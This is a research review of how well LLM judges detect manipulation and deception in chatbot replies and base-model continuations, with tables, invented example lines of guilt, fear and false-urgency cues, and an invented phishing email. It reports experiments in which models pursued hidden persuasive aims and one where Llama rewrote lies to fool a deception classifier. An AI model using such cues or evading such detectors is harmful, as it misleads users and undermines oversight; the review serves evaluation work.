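A developer who uses a language model to judge how often a chatbot puts people under false time pressure needs to define that pressure in the judge's prompt. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressuring someone to decide or act by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. Despite the name, this definition doesn't require the deadline to be invented. A judge that followed it literally might flag "The offer ends on Friday, so decide this week" even if the offer does end on Friday.

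Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt includes labelled examples, which can make a definition of manipulation clearer. For instance, it might include one reply that mentions a deadline as useful information and another that uses it as a threat.

The developer also has to choose the unit of text and the type of score. Judging single replies makes it easy to count cues, but the judge may miss that the chatbot has brought up the same deadline four times. Judging whole conversations solves that problem but gives less information about where the pressure occurred. Yes-or-no answers for each cue give a simple rate, while ratings from 1 to 5 show degrees but need a cut-off.

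Finally, people have to check the judge. At least two people should label a sample of texts using the same definitions, without seeing the judge's answers. The sample should include harmless texts and difficult ones. If the developers then rewrite the prompt to improve the score, they need a fresh sample to tell whether the judge improved.

### Film dialogues and false alarms

An early test of language models as judges of manipulation used the film dialogues in *MentalManip*. Three students labelled each dialogue as manipulative or not, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.60. The researchers then gave three language models the 899 dialogues that all three students had labelled not manipulative, and asked whether each contained manipulation.

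| Model | Harmless dialogues flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 312 | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B | 879 | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 895 | 99.6% |

The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to label profanity and general rudeness as manipulation. These models are far weaker than current ones. The 35% also probably overstates how often even GPT-4 Turbo would flag ordinary film dialogue, because most of the candidates for the dataset came from a pool that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged as manipulative. Many of the harmless dialogues were therefore probably in the test because GPT-4 Turbo had wrongly flagged them.

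Accuracy is misleading here because about 69% of the dialogues were manipulative. Llama-2-13B flagged nearly every dialogue and reached 0.70 accuracy on the test set, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 0.66. The published figures imply an MCC of about 0.26 for GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.1 for Llama-2-13B.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose to 0.72 when the prompt included three labelled dialogues, mainly because it missed fewer manipulative ones. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on other dialogues from *MentalManip* raised its accuracy to 0.77. Fine-tuning it on datasets about toxicity and mental health made little difference, which suggests that recognizing manipulation is a separate skill.

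Naming the technique was much harder. GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the dialogues that annotators labelled "playing the victim", but only about one in 18 of its flags for this technique matched a label. Some of the unmatched flags may have been reasonable, because each annotator could choose at most three techniques and a technique counted only if two annotators chose it.

### Describing behavior before judging it

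*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic conversations and a more elaborate prompt. Its 220 dialogues come from *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants form alliances and vote each other out. Half contain manipulation, often involving more than two people. Five students labelled the dialogues with an agreement (kappa) of 0.43, so the task was hard for people too.

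The prompt has two stages. The model first lists what each person says and does, including non-verbal behavior such as sighing, and notes where their words and actions conflict. It then uses the list to infer people's attitudes and decide whether anyone is being manipulative, and how. If a contestant promises to protect an ally and later asks someone else to vote against that ally, the list should contain both statements.

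With this method, GPT-4o identified techniques with an accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.39 for a few-shot prompt and 0.34 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On dialogues from *MentalManip*, the two-stage prompt scored 0.45 and step-by-step reasoning 0.35. The method seems to help, but its 0.03 lead over the few-shot prompt is only about seven of the 220 dialogues.

The improvement in F1 is harder to assess. Khanna and colleagues report an F1 of 0.37 for the *Survivor* dialogues, which is higher than both the precision (0.31) and the recall (0.20). This is impossible if the researchers averaged all three the same way.

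### Eight cues in real conversations

AI developers want to know whether a model manipulates its users, rather than whether film characters or contestants manipulate each other. Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to change the minds of people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the government should invest in high-speed rail. Two groups then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that mostly argued for one side. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

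In both groups, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the railway. In the explicit steering group, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering group, they didn't instruct it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

A few-shot LLM judge checked every reply in the public-policy conversations for eight cues. The examples below are invented.

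| Cue | What a model arguing for the railway might write |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Commuters up north have suffered for years. Could you really vote against them?" |
| Appeal to fear | "Without this line, your town will be dead in ten years." |
| Othering and maligning | "The only people against it are selfish landowners." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the papers print about the cost." |
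| Doubt in one's perception | "You only think your commute is fine because you've stopped noticing." |
| False promise | "Once it opens, you'll have a better job within a year." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone your age is already behind it." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Support it this week or the chance is gone forever." |

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. The large difference suggests that the judge can detect cues, since the model was instructed to use them under explicit steering.

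### Clear cases and hard cases

Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge in several ways, with very different results. For each cue, they assembled clear positive and negative examples, which two to five outside experts on manipulation and persuasion had labelled. They also made a "challenge set" of up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The set contained many borderline cases and no obviously harmless ones. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples, and experts also labelled a small number.

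| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts, clear cases | Accuracy 0.95, precision 0.93, recall 0.94 |
| Judge and non-experts, challenge set | Accuracy 0.57, precision 0.70 |
| Judge and experts, part of the challenge set | Alpha 0.15 |
| Non-experts and experts, part of the challenge set | Alpha −0.05 |

The researchers point out that the experts agreed more with the judge than with the non-experts, and suggest that the judge has learned a more stable, though conservative, idea of the cues. But an alpha of 0.15 is still close to chance, and the experts labelled only a few replies. The result gives more reason to doubt the non-experts' labels than to trust the judge.

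The 8.8% under non-explicit steering is probably not mostly false alarms. The results on clear cases imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If the judge made that many mistakes on each cue independently, it would find at least one of the eight cues in roughly a third of harmless replies. But in conversations with simulated users where the model was only supposed to help the user reach a decision, the judge flagged just 1.9% of replies.

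The judge might more often flag a model as manipulative when it argues forcefully but fairly. The experiment had no condition in which the model tried to persuade people using only good evidence, so it can't show how well the judge distinguishes manipulation from honest advocacy.

Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real people. In the simulated conversations, the judge flagged 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real participants.

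### Do more cues change more minds?

The table below shows how many participants switched sides after initially disagreeing with the model or the cards. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

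On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could easily be chance. The result for finance was similar. But on health, explicit steering changed significantly more minds. The judge didn't score the health conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulative cues made the difference. The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that how often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't *consistently* predict how effective it is at changing minds, but it doesn't show that the cues never work.

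Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between cues and effects in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. The researchers applied prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion to all the conversations and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed.

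Scores from the *MentalManip* prompt had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change in a person's opinion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, at 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the person's new opinion directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Shen and colleagues stress that the earlier prompts may still be good at finding manipulative language, since predicting its effect is a different task. Their measure also included changes in either direction, so moving away from the model's advice counted as much as moving toward it.

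### Judges that agreed less with people

Shen and colleagues also built a judge to check whether GPT-4o had followed its instructions. Two trained people rated 17 conversations on several scales from 1 to 5. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61 on how manipulative a conversation was and 0.80 on how strongly the model pursued a hidden aim. They also labeled the tactic used in each of 98 turns, with an alpha of 0.47.

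The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge uses the scale in the same way as people. These are the average ratings for how strongly the model pursued a hidden aim:

| | Model had a hidden aim | Model had no hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
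| People | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Judge | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The judge ranked the two groups correctly but gave much lower ratings to conversations with a hidden aim. A developer who counted only ratings of 3 or more would probably have missed most of those conversations.

In a more recent study, an LLM classifier barely agreed with people. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, designed a chat interface that warns users about manipulation during a conversation by tagging manipulative replies, highlighting the relevant words and explaining which hidden aim they may serve. To test whether a classifier could supply the tags, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. Their kappas with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, while the classifier's kappas with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11.

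The researchers therefore stopped using the classifier and took the tags from the manipulative chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one of 17 tactics and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed that choice as a warning. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's harmful aim than those who didn't.

So warnings can help people resist manipulation, but a real manipulative chatbot wouldn't provide its plan. The experiment also doesn't show how much the accuracy of the tags mattered, because participants saw them together with a general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, which might have had much of the effect on its own.

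### Why the results differ so much

The scores below use different measures, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Text | Task | Agreement between people | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogues | Manipulative or not | Kappa 0.60 | Accuracy 0.66 to 0.72 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| *Survivor* dialogues | Name the techniques | Kappa 0.43 (manipulative or not) | Accuracy 0.42 (GPT-4o) |
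| Policy replies, clear cases | Eight cues | – | Accuracy 0.95 |
| Policy replies, challenge set | Eight cues | Alpha −0.05 (experts and non-experts) | Alpha 0.15 (experts) |
| Advice conversations | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.61 (manipulation) | Correlation 0.57 |
| Advice replies | Tactics and hidden aims | Kappa 0.35 to 0.49 | Kappa 0.01 to 0.11 |

The choice of test cases probably explains much of the variation. Akbulut and colleagues used the same definitions for the clear cases and the challenge set, but the results ranged from excellent to poor. On the challenge set, their judge's agreement with experts was not much better than the failed classifier's agreement with Smith and colleagues. A judge can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.95 on hand-picked examples and still perform poorly on borderline replies.

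A judge's kappa also depends on how common manipulation is in the sample. Suppose a judge finds 94% of replies that contain a cue and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. With these same error rates, its kappa is 0.89 if 40% of the replies contain the cue, but only 0.41 if 2% do.

Some definitions of manipulation techniques can't be applied from the wording alone. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, so judging it requires knowing how great the danger is. A false promise is one that the speaker can't ensure and that is unlikely to come true. Shaming someone is easier to recognize from the wording. Long lists of techniques also make judging harder because the judge has to choose between similar labels, such as guilt, shame and pity.

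The wording of the instructions also affects agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using ratings of school essays and of how well models follow instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a person and a judge rank every pair of texts in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders.

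On one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau for the quality of the ideas was 0.47 when it judged each criterion in a separate prompt, and 0.55 when the prompts also included context and three example essays (one good, one average and one poor). The same additions made no difference to Llama 3.1 70B on this criterion and slightly reduced its agreement on how well the essays were organized. Across their tests, Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context tended to help, while complex instructions and strict rules for combining scores tended to reduce agreement. The models also agreed more with people when people agreed more with each other.

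These effects may differ in size for manipulation, but they suggest some simple experiments. Smith and colleagues' classifier might do better with one prompt per tactic and examples of borderline replies. The rule for combining answers can also cause errors. Akbulut and colleagues counted a reply as manipulative if it contained any of the eight cues, so one wrongly detected cue was enough to flag it.

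### A model's rank depends on the task

Even a perfect judge might not show which of two models is generally more manipulative. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five tasks and later added a sixth task. It scored the models with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge, so judge errors can't explain the results.

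| Task | What counted as manipulation |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating the value of a resource to oneself by more than 10% |
| Debate | Shifting the beliefs of a jury of language models towards a false claim |
| Village | Keeping tokens instead of contributing to a common pool |
| Sales | Giving misleading or false answers about a product |
| Committee | Giving inflated ratings to a secretly favored candidate |

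The researchers ranked the models on each task, using the scenarios whose instructions permitted manipulation. The average rank correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, so a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. For example, the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, the correlation between any two tasks is very imprecise, though the average across pairs is more informative. The tasks also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, or how successfully a model persuades the jury, while the sales score measures propensity, or how often a model misleads the buyer. The village score arguably measures selfishness, since a villager can keep its tokens without misleading anyone.

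The debates have the two strongest negative correlations, −0.60 with the village and −0.54 with sales. Without these two pairs, the average correlation would be about 0.21. That is still low, so a developer who wants to know whether a model will mislead customers should test it on sales conversations rather than rely on its debate score.

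## Can the text alone show manipulation?

Better prompts won't make judges agree if the information they need isn't in the text. The philosopher Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that wording alone is unlikely to settle whether something is manipulative. One example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation. In steps, the argument is:

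1. The same words can be manipulative in one situation and innocent in another.
2. The difference lies in the situation, especially in why the speaker chose those words.
3. A detector that receives only the words has to give them the same label in both situations.
4. Its label is therefore wrong in one of them, and no list of textual patterns can define manipulation.

A detector that gets the whole conversation will do better than one that gets a single sentence. It may find the promise itself, or detect that the speaker has mentioned it six times. But the argument applies to whole conversations too, because the transcript could look exactly the same whether the promise was made only in a phone call or never made.

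Klenk also concludes that emotional words are unlikely to be reliable indicators of manipulation, because an appeal to emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This step is weaker, because a sign can be useful evidence without being either. Fever, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for flu, but doctors rightly treat it as evidence. How strongly a guilt-laden sentence suggests manipulation depends on how often people write such sentences without manipulating anyone, which researchers would have to measure.

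### What a detector would have to know

The information a detector lacks depends on which theory of manipulation is right. The table shows the three main families of theories and a fourth theory that Klenk defends.

| Theory | Someone manipulates a person by … | What a detector would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | getting around their deliberation | What happened in the reader's mind |
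| Trickery | trying to give them a faulty belief, desire or emotion | The facts, and often what the writer believed |
| Pressure | making it costly to refuse, short of coercion | What the reader stood to lose |
| Indifference | influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons | Why the writer chose this method |

Akbulut and colleagues take the first view. Klenk objects that people often accept what a trustworthy person tells them without thinking it through, which isn't manipulation, and that peer pressure doesn't seem to bypass anyone's reason.

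Theorists who see manipulation as a form of trickery disagree about whether the belief or emotion must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator only has to think it is. A fact-checker could help a detector with the first version, but the second requires knowing what the writer thinks.

Pressure is often visible in the wording, but its strength depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The doctor's authority makes this hard to resist, while the same remark from a stranger would put little pressure on the patient.

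The indifference theory is the hardest for detectors to apply. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because such arguments are the best way to win. Under the theory, this is manipulation, although an honest politician might give the same speech word for word. A developer who mainly wants to protect readers may not mind missing this case, since the voters got good reasons.

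The theory's advantage is that it doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. Suppose a shop's software tries several web pages and keeps whichever sells the most. It may settle on a manipulative page that nobody planned, which the trickery theory would miss. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Researchers can't run this comparison on a human salesperson, but they could give a language model the same request twice, once telling it to sell and once telling it to inform. A difference between the answers would be evidence of indifference, though the politician who uses sound arguments would still pass. Klenk also acknowledges that the theory may make all generative AI count as manipulative.

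Other definitions depend on a statement's effect on people, not the writer's state of mind. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls an AI's statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Researchers could test this by giving people that information and time. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly defines deception as a signal systematically causing false beliefs that change people's actions in the sender's favor. Applying either definition requires data about readers, not just a count of manipulative cues.

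### A truthful warning full of fear

Suppose the people in a valley receive this (invented) message from the fire service:

> The fire has crossed Miller Road and will reach Elm Valley within the hour. Leave now. If you stay, you could die, and nobody will be able to come for you. Do not stop to pack. Most of your neighbours have already gone.

A technique detector could reasonably label this message as an appeal to fear and an appeal to popularity, and a detector of conversational cues might also flag urgency. But if every sentence is true, few people would call the message manipulative.

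The trickery theory explains why. An emotion is faulty only if it doesn't fit the situation, and fear fits an approaching fire. The pressure theory supports the same conclusion, because the danger of staying comes from the fire and not from the fire service. A strict version of the bypassing theory is harder to reconcile with this conclusion, because the message discourages people from deliberating for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to that theory, noting that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information.

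Now suppose burglars sent the same message to empty the houses, and there was no fire. The wording is identical, but the message is clearly a trick. The most useful extra information is therefore whether there is a fire, which a detector with access to official incident reports could check.

The sender's goal matters less once we know whether the warning is true. If burglars sent a fire warning to get residents out of their homes while a real fire happened to be approaching, the residents would still have an excellent reason to leave. Only the indifference theory would clearly count this as manipulation, because the burglars didn't care whether the warning was true.

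Whether a message counts as manipulative can also depend on the reader's situation. "Leave now" may be dangerous advice for someone whose only road out is already burning. By Tarsney's standard, even an honest warning would then manipulate that reader, because it leads them away from the choice they would make with full information. A definition based on effects can therefore flag honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

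### A polite letter that leaves something out

The second (also invented) message is from a financial adviser:

> Thank you for your patience, Mr Hall. I have compared the two savings plans you asked about. Over the past five years, the Harbour plan paid 6% a year and your current plan paid 4%. Switching is free. Please take as long as you need to decide, and call me if anything is unclear.

All of this is true, but the letter doesn't mention that Harbour customers lose a fifth of their money if they withdraw it within ten years. A technique detector would probably find nothing, and so would a careful human annotator who had only the letter.

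Advertisers often mislead by omission. Tarsney describes a carmaker that mentions its safety award but leaves out that a competitor won one from a more credible organization. People tolerate this because they expect it from advertisers and can adjust for it. Tarsney argues for stricter standards for AI, partly because it can produce such messages in enormous numbers and tailor them to individuals.

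An LLM judge is much more likely to detect manipulation if it receives the relevant facts, such as a plan's terms, along with the text. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft system for auditing AI models, includes misleading omission among its criteria for deception. In its example, a model outputs "The plan is approved" although, according to the facts supplied to the judge, approval depends on a safety review. The judge has to rely on those facts instead of its own knowledge of the world. An incomplete answer counts as deceptive only if it creates a false impression that could affect the user's understanding or decisions.

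Fogliato and colleagues considered counting only intentional falsehoods as deception but decided against it because a transcript alone doesn't reveal intent. As a result, an adviser who had never heard of the penalty would get the same score as one who hid it to earn a commission. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the adviser's training materials or letters to other clients. If a language model wrote the letter, its instructions might show whether the operator had told it to push the Harbour plan.

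Whether the omission matters also depends on Mr Hall's plans. If he plans to buy a house next year, the penalty could harm him badly. If he won't touch the money for 20 years, he might choose the Harbour plan even after reading all the terms, in which case the letter would not have manipulated him by Tarsney's standard.

### Can a list of signs still measure risk?

Klenk considers the reply to the sceptical argument that a classifier for manipulation could work like those for hate speech, which track a list of signs without capturing what all hate speech has in common. Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen argue that no feature is necessary for manipulation, and Cohen holds that cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear examples.

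If they are right, a list of signs is the best anyone can do. But many of the signs on Cohen's list aren't features of wording. They include exploiting the target's vulnerabilities, having unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

Klenk objects that a classifier would have to account for many contextual factors that are hard to identify and represent. This objection is strong against a verdict on a single message, but weaker against an estimate over many messages. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's guilt-laden replies are manipulative, compared with 5% of its other replies. A guilt label doesn't show whether a particular reply is manipulative. But if the share of guilt-laden replies doubles and those two percentages stay the same, the chatbot has become more manipulative.

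This reply works only if the errors balance out. In a collection of 100 true evacuation warnings and 100 misleading letters, a detector that flagged every warning and no letters would correctly report that half the messages are manipulative, even though every label would be wrong. The same detector would flag everything the fire service wrote and nothing the adviser wrote.

More generally, let *m* be the share of texts that are manipulative, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The share it flags is, on average,

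$$q = r\,m + f(1 - m)$$

Collecting more texts brings the measured share closer to *q*, not to *m*. If two models, A and B, have the same *r* and *f*, however, the comparison between them is still informative:

$$q_B - q_A = (r - f)(m_B - m_A)$$

As long as *r* is greater than *f*, the more manipulative model gets more flags. This invented example adds a third model with a different false-positive rate.

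| Model | Manipulative replies | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 17% |
| B | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 24% |
| C | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 26% |

The detector ranks A and B correctly. C is no more manipulative than A, but it gets the most flags because more of its harmless replies sound urgent or emotional. Testing more replies from each model wouldn't change this. Researchers could correct the estimates by measuring *r* and *f* separately for each model, but the people who label the sample would need the missing context too.

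### Two judges with nearly the same total

The audit by Fogliato and colleagues shows that a matching total can be misleading. Three models each held 120 conversations with a simulated user, and then all three judged every conversation for deception. The table shows the share of conversations that passed.

| Model in the conversation | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
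|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

On GPT-5.5's conversations, the first two judges' flag rates differ by only two percentage points, but the judges often flagged different conversations. Of the 120 conversations, 10 were flagged by both judges and 26 by only one. Claude more often flagged mild concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual lapses.

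These differences happened to cancel out for GPT-5.5's conversations, but not for Claude's, where the same two judges' scores differ by 33 points. The judges also disagree about which of the two models is more deceptive. Each judge gave its own conversations the highest pass rate, which might be a bias towards its own writing, but three models are too few to tell.

Chance explains little of the disagreement between the judges. When GPT-5.5 judged the same conversations five times, its pass rate stayed between 81% and 83%. A larger sample would therefore have made each judge's pass rate more precise without bringing the judges' rates closer together.

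### Making lies sound true

Rewriting by a language model can also bias a deception detector towards labelling text as truthful. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that separates true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. They asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase stories and keep the meaning, but didn't mention deception. The classifier then labelled 35% of the lies as truthful but fewer than 1% of the true stories as deceptive.

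If the classifier had correctly labelled 200 lies and 800 true stories before they were paraphrased, errors at these rates would reduce the number of flags from 200 to about 136. Someone tracking that number would conclude that lying had fallen by a third, although the paraphrases changed only how the stories sounded. When the researchers told Llama to make lies sound true and gave it up to ten attempts with feedback from the classifier, it succeeded with 91% of the lies.

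Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier, and only on stories it had first labelled correctly with high confidence. Any rewording might have changed some of those labels. But that should affect true stories as well as lies, so it doesn't easily explain why nearly all the changes went in one direction.

Detecting invented stories also differs from detecting manipulation, and the letter to Mr Hall contains no lie. A model's paraphrase might remove the guilt and urgency that a manipulation detector relies on, or add warmth and flattery that the original lacked. Detectors could therefore err in different directions, and researchers would have to test each one on texts whose circumstances they know.

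## Can these tools measure manipulation in base-model continuations?

No published study appears to have run a technique, phishing or manipulation detector on base-model continuations. Researchers have measured how toxic such continuations are, how one base model's propaganda affected readers, and how base models' writing style differs from people's. Their work suggests that detectors could help measure manipulation in continuations, but only if people also label continuations from each model. Otherwise, the share of texts that a detector flags could mostly reflect its mistakes.

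### The nearest existing studies

The obvious template is the toxicity test in which Gehman and colleagues had models complete half-sentences from the web. They reported the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, which was 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. This measure shows whether a model can produce toxic text but is a poor guide to how often it does. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.6% chance would be enough to produce the 48%.

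The same measure also multiplies false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations 93% of the time. A study of manipulation should therefore report the average share of manipulative continuations.

The second halves that people wrote are not a fair baseline either. Gehman and colleagues took a quarter of their sentences from each of four toxicity ranges. When a sentence from the top range had a harmless first half, the toxicity had to be in the second half. *GLaM*, a 2021 paper on a newer language model, reports a similar test and attributes the high toxicity of human continuations after harmless prompts to this sampling.

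No single test has replaced this one. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still scored GPT-2's continuations with Perspective. *TriEval* (2026) uses an LLM judge instead, because Perspective can change between versions. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) changed the prompts, rewriting harmful requests as openings for a base model to complete. These attacks succeeded 44% of the time with a standard base model and 11% with one trained on safer data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reused these prompts. The prompts test whether a model goes along with a harmful request, for example by giving dangerous instructions, so a guilt trip would not count.

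The best evidence on propaganda from a base model concerns its effect on readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) generated articles with GPT-3 davinci. Gehman and colleagues use that name for the pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, so the articles were almost certainly base-model continuations. Each prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated topics and one or two sentences stating the main point of a real article from a Russian or Iranian campaign. The model wrote three articles on each of six topics, and the researchers discarded output only if it was too short or too long.

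In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 US adults, 24.4% of those who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the main claim of the propaganda about it. Agreement was 43.5% among those who had read one of GPT-3's articles and 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda. When the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that never made the intended claim were excluded, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant.

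These results show what davinci could write, but not how often it writes propaganda. The prompt consisted of propaganda, so a model that continues text well should have produced more of it. The articles may also have changed minds without using any technique on the lists. For example, one claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, and readers might believe a news article that stated this plainly. Running a technique detector on the 18 articles would be an easy first step, although 18 is too few to show whether the detector's labels predict the effect on readers.

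Two studies of writing style come closer to a sound design. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) gave models roughly 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts and compared their output with the next 500 words of the human text. The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features about as often as people did, while the instruction-tuned versions differed much more.

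Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used a similar procedure in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* and scored the texts on six dimensions of style. One dimension, "overt expression of persuasion", combines grammatical features such as conditionals and modal verbs, so a safety notice full of "must" could score high without being manipulative. The base model davinci-002 differed significantly from the human continuations on this dimension. But the human texts also shifted considerably between their first and second halves, so researchers can't attribute every change after the opening to the model.

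In *PsyScam* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues had eight models, mostly chat models, continue the openings of real scam messages. They told each model which of nine psychological techniques to use, then had a language model label the result. The labels matched the intended set exactly in 25% to 34% of cases. Labelling errors may partly explain these low rates, because the labeller tended to report more techniques than were present, and one extra label ruled out an exact match. Since the prompts named the techniques, the study doesn't show which ones the models would use without being told.

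### What makes continuations hard to label

Suppose a base model receives the opening "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity on your account." Here are four invented continuations:

| Continuation | What a detector might find | What the text is |
|---|---|---|
| "Confirm your password within 24 hours or we will close it." | Threat, deadline, request for a password | A phishing email |
| "Emails that start like this are often fake. They may threaten to close your account unless you confirm your password." | Threat, request for a password | Advice on fraud |
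| "Marta read it aloud in a silly voice. 'Confirm your password or lose everything!'" | Threat, request for a password | A short story |
| "Your account is important. Your account is important. Your account is" | Repetition | A model stuck in a loop |

Only the first is an attempt at phishing, and nobody has sent that email. A post-trained model in a chat normally uses "you" for the user, but *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that post-training creates this convention. In a base model's phishing email, "you" is a customer who doesn't exist. Researchers can ask whether the text would be manipulative if someone sent it, but they can't measure its effect until they show it to readers.

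The opening largely determines the genre of the continuation. *GLaM* found that its model's continuations became more toxic as the prompts did, and that the model followed the prompts more closely than people had. Suppose a model writes something manipulative after 1% of encyclopedia openings and 30% of openings from scam emails. Its overall rate is 3.9% if a tenth of the openings come from scam emails and 15.5% if half do. An overall rate is therefore meaningless unless the researchers also describe the openings.

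Quoted speech also complicates measurement. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every unmodified model to produce at least one highly toxic continuation. The harmless-looking prompts often contained an opening quotation mark, which makes the model likely to continue with someone's speech. Manipulation detectors would have the same problem, especially a judge built on film dialogues, because its training examples are lines spoken by characters. Such a judge could correctly recognize a manipulative character in a novel even though the novelist isn't manipulating the reader.

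Continuations can also be cut short or become incoherent. Gehman and colleagues stopped the models after 20 tokens, and a phishing email that short may not yet include its request. Longer texts have more room to drift. In one of Reinhart and colleagues' texts, a Llama base model wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times. A detector that counts repetition as a propaganda technique would flag such a text many times, and a few such texts could noticeably raise the average across all texts.

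Researchers have to decide whether to give the detector the opening text that the base model continued. Including the opening may lead the detector to flag a harmless continuation because the opening contained a threat, but omitting it removes the context that shows "Do it before noon" refers to a password. A reasonable compromise is to supply the opening as context but score only the continuation.

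### What each kind of detector can contribute

No existing detector fits all four continuations in the table, but each kind can do part of the work.

| Detector | Can contribute | Can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Technique detector | Counts of visible techniques, such as loaded language, after openings from news and speeches | Whether an argument is fair, or what the text leaves out |
| Phishing detector | Signs of a deceptive request after openings from emails | Who sent the message, since nobody did |
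| LLM judge | Separate answers about cues, requests and quoted speech, using the opening as context | Facts missing from both the text and the prompt |
| Toxicity classifier | A check on whether a supposed fall in manipulation is really a fall in rudeness | Polite pressure or deception |
| Measures of grammatical style | Evidence that two models write differently, which could change a detector's errors | Whether either model is manipulative |

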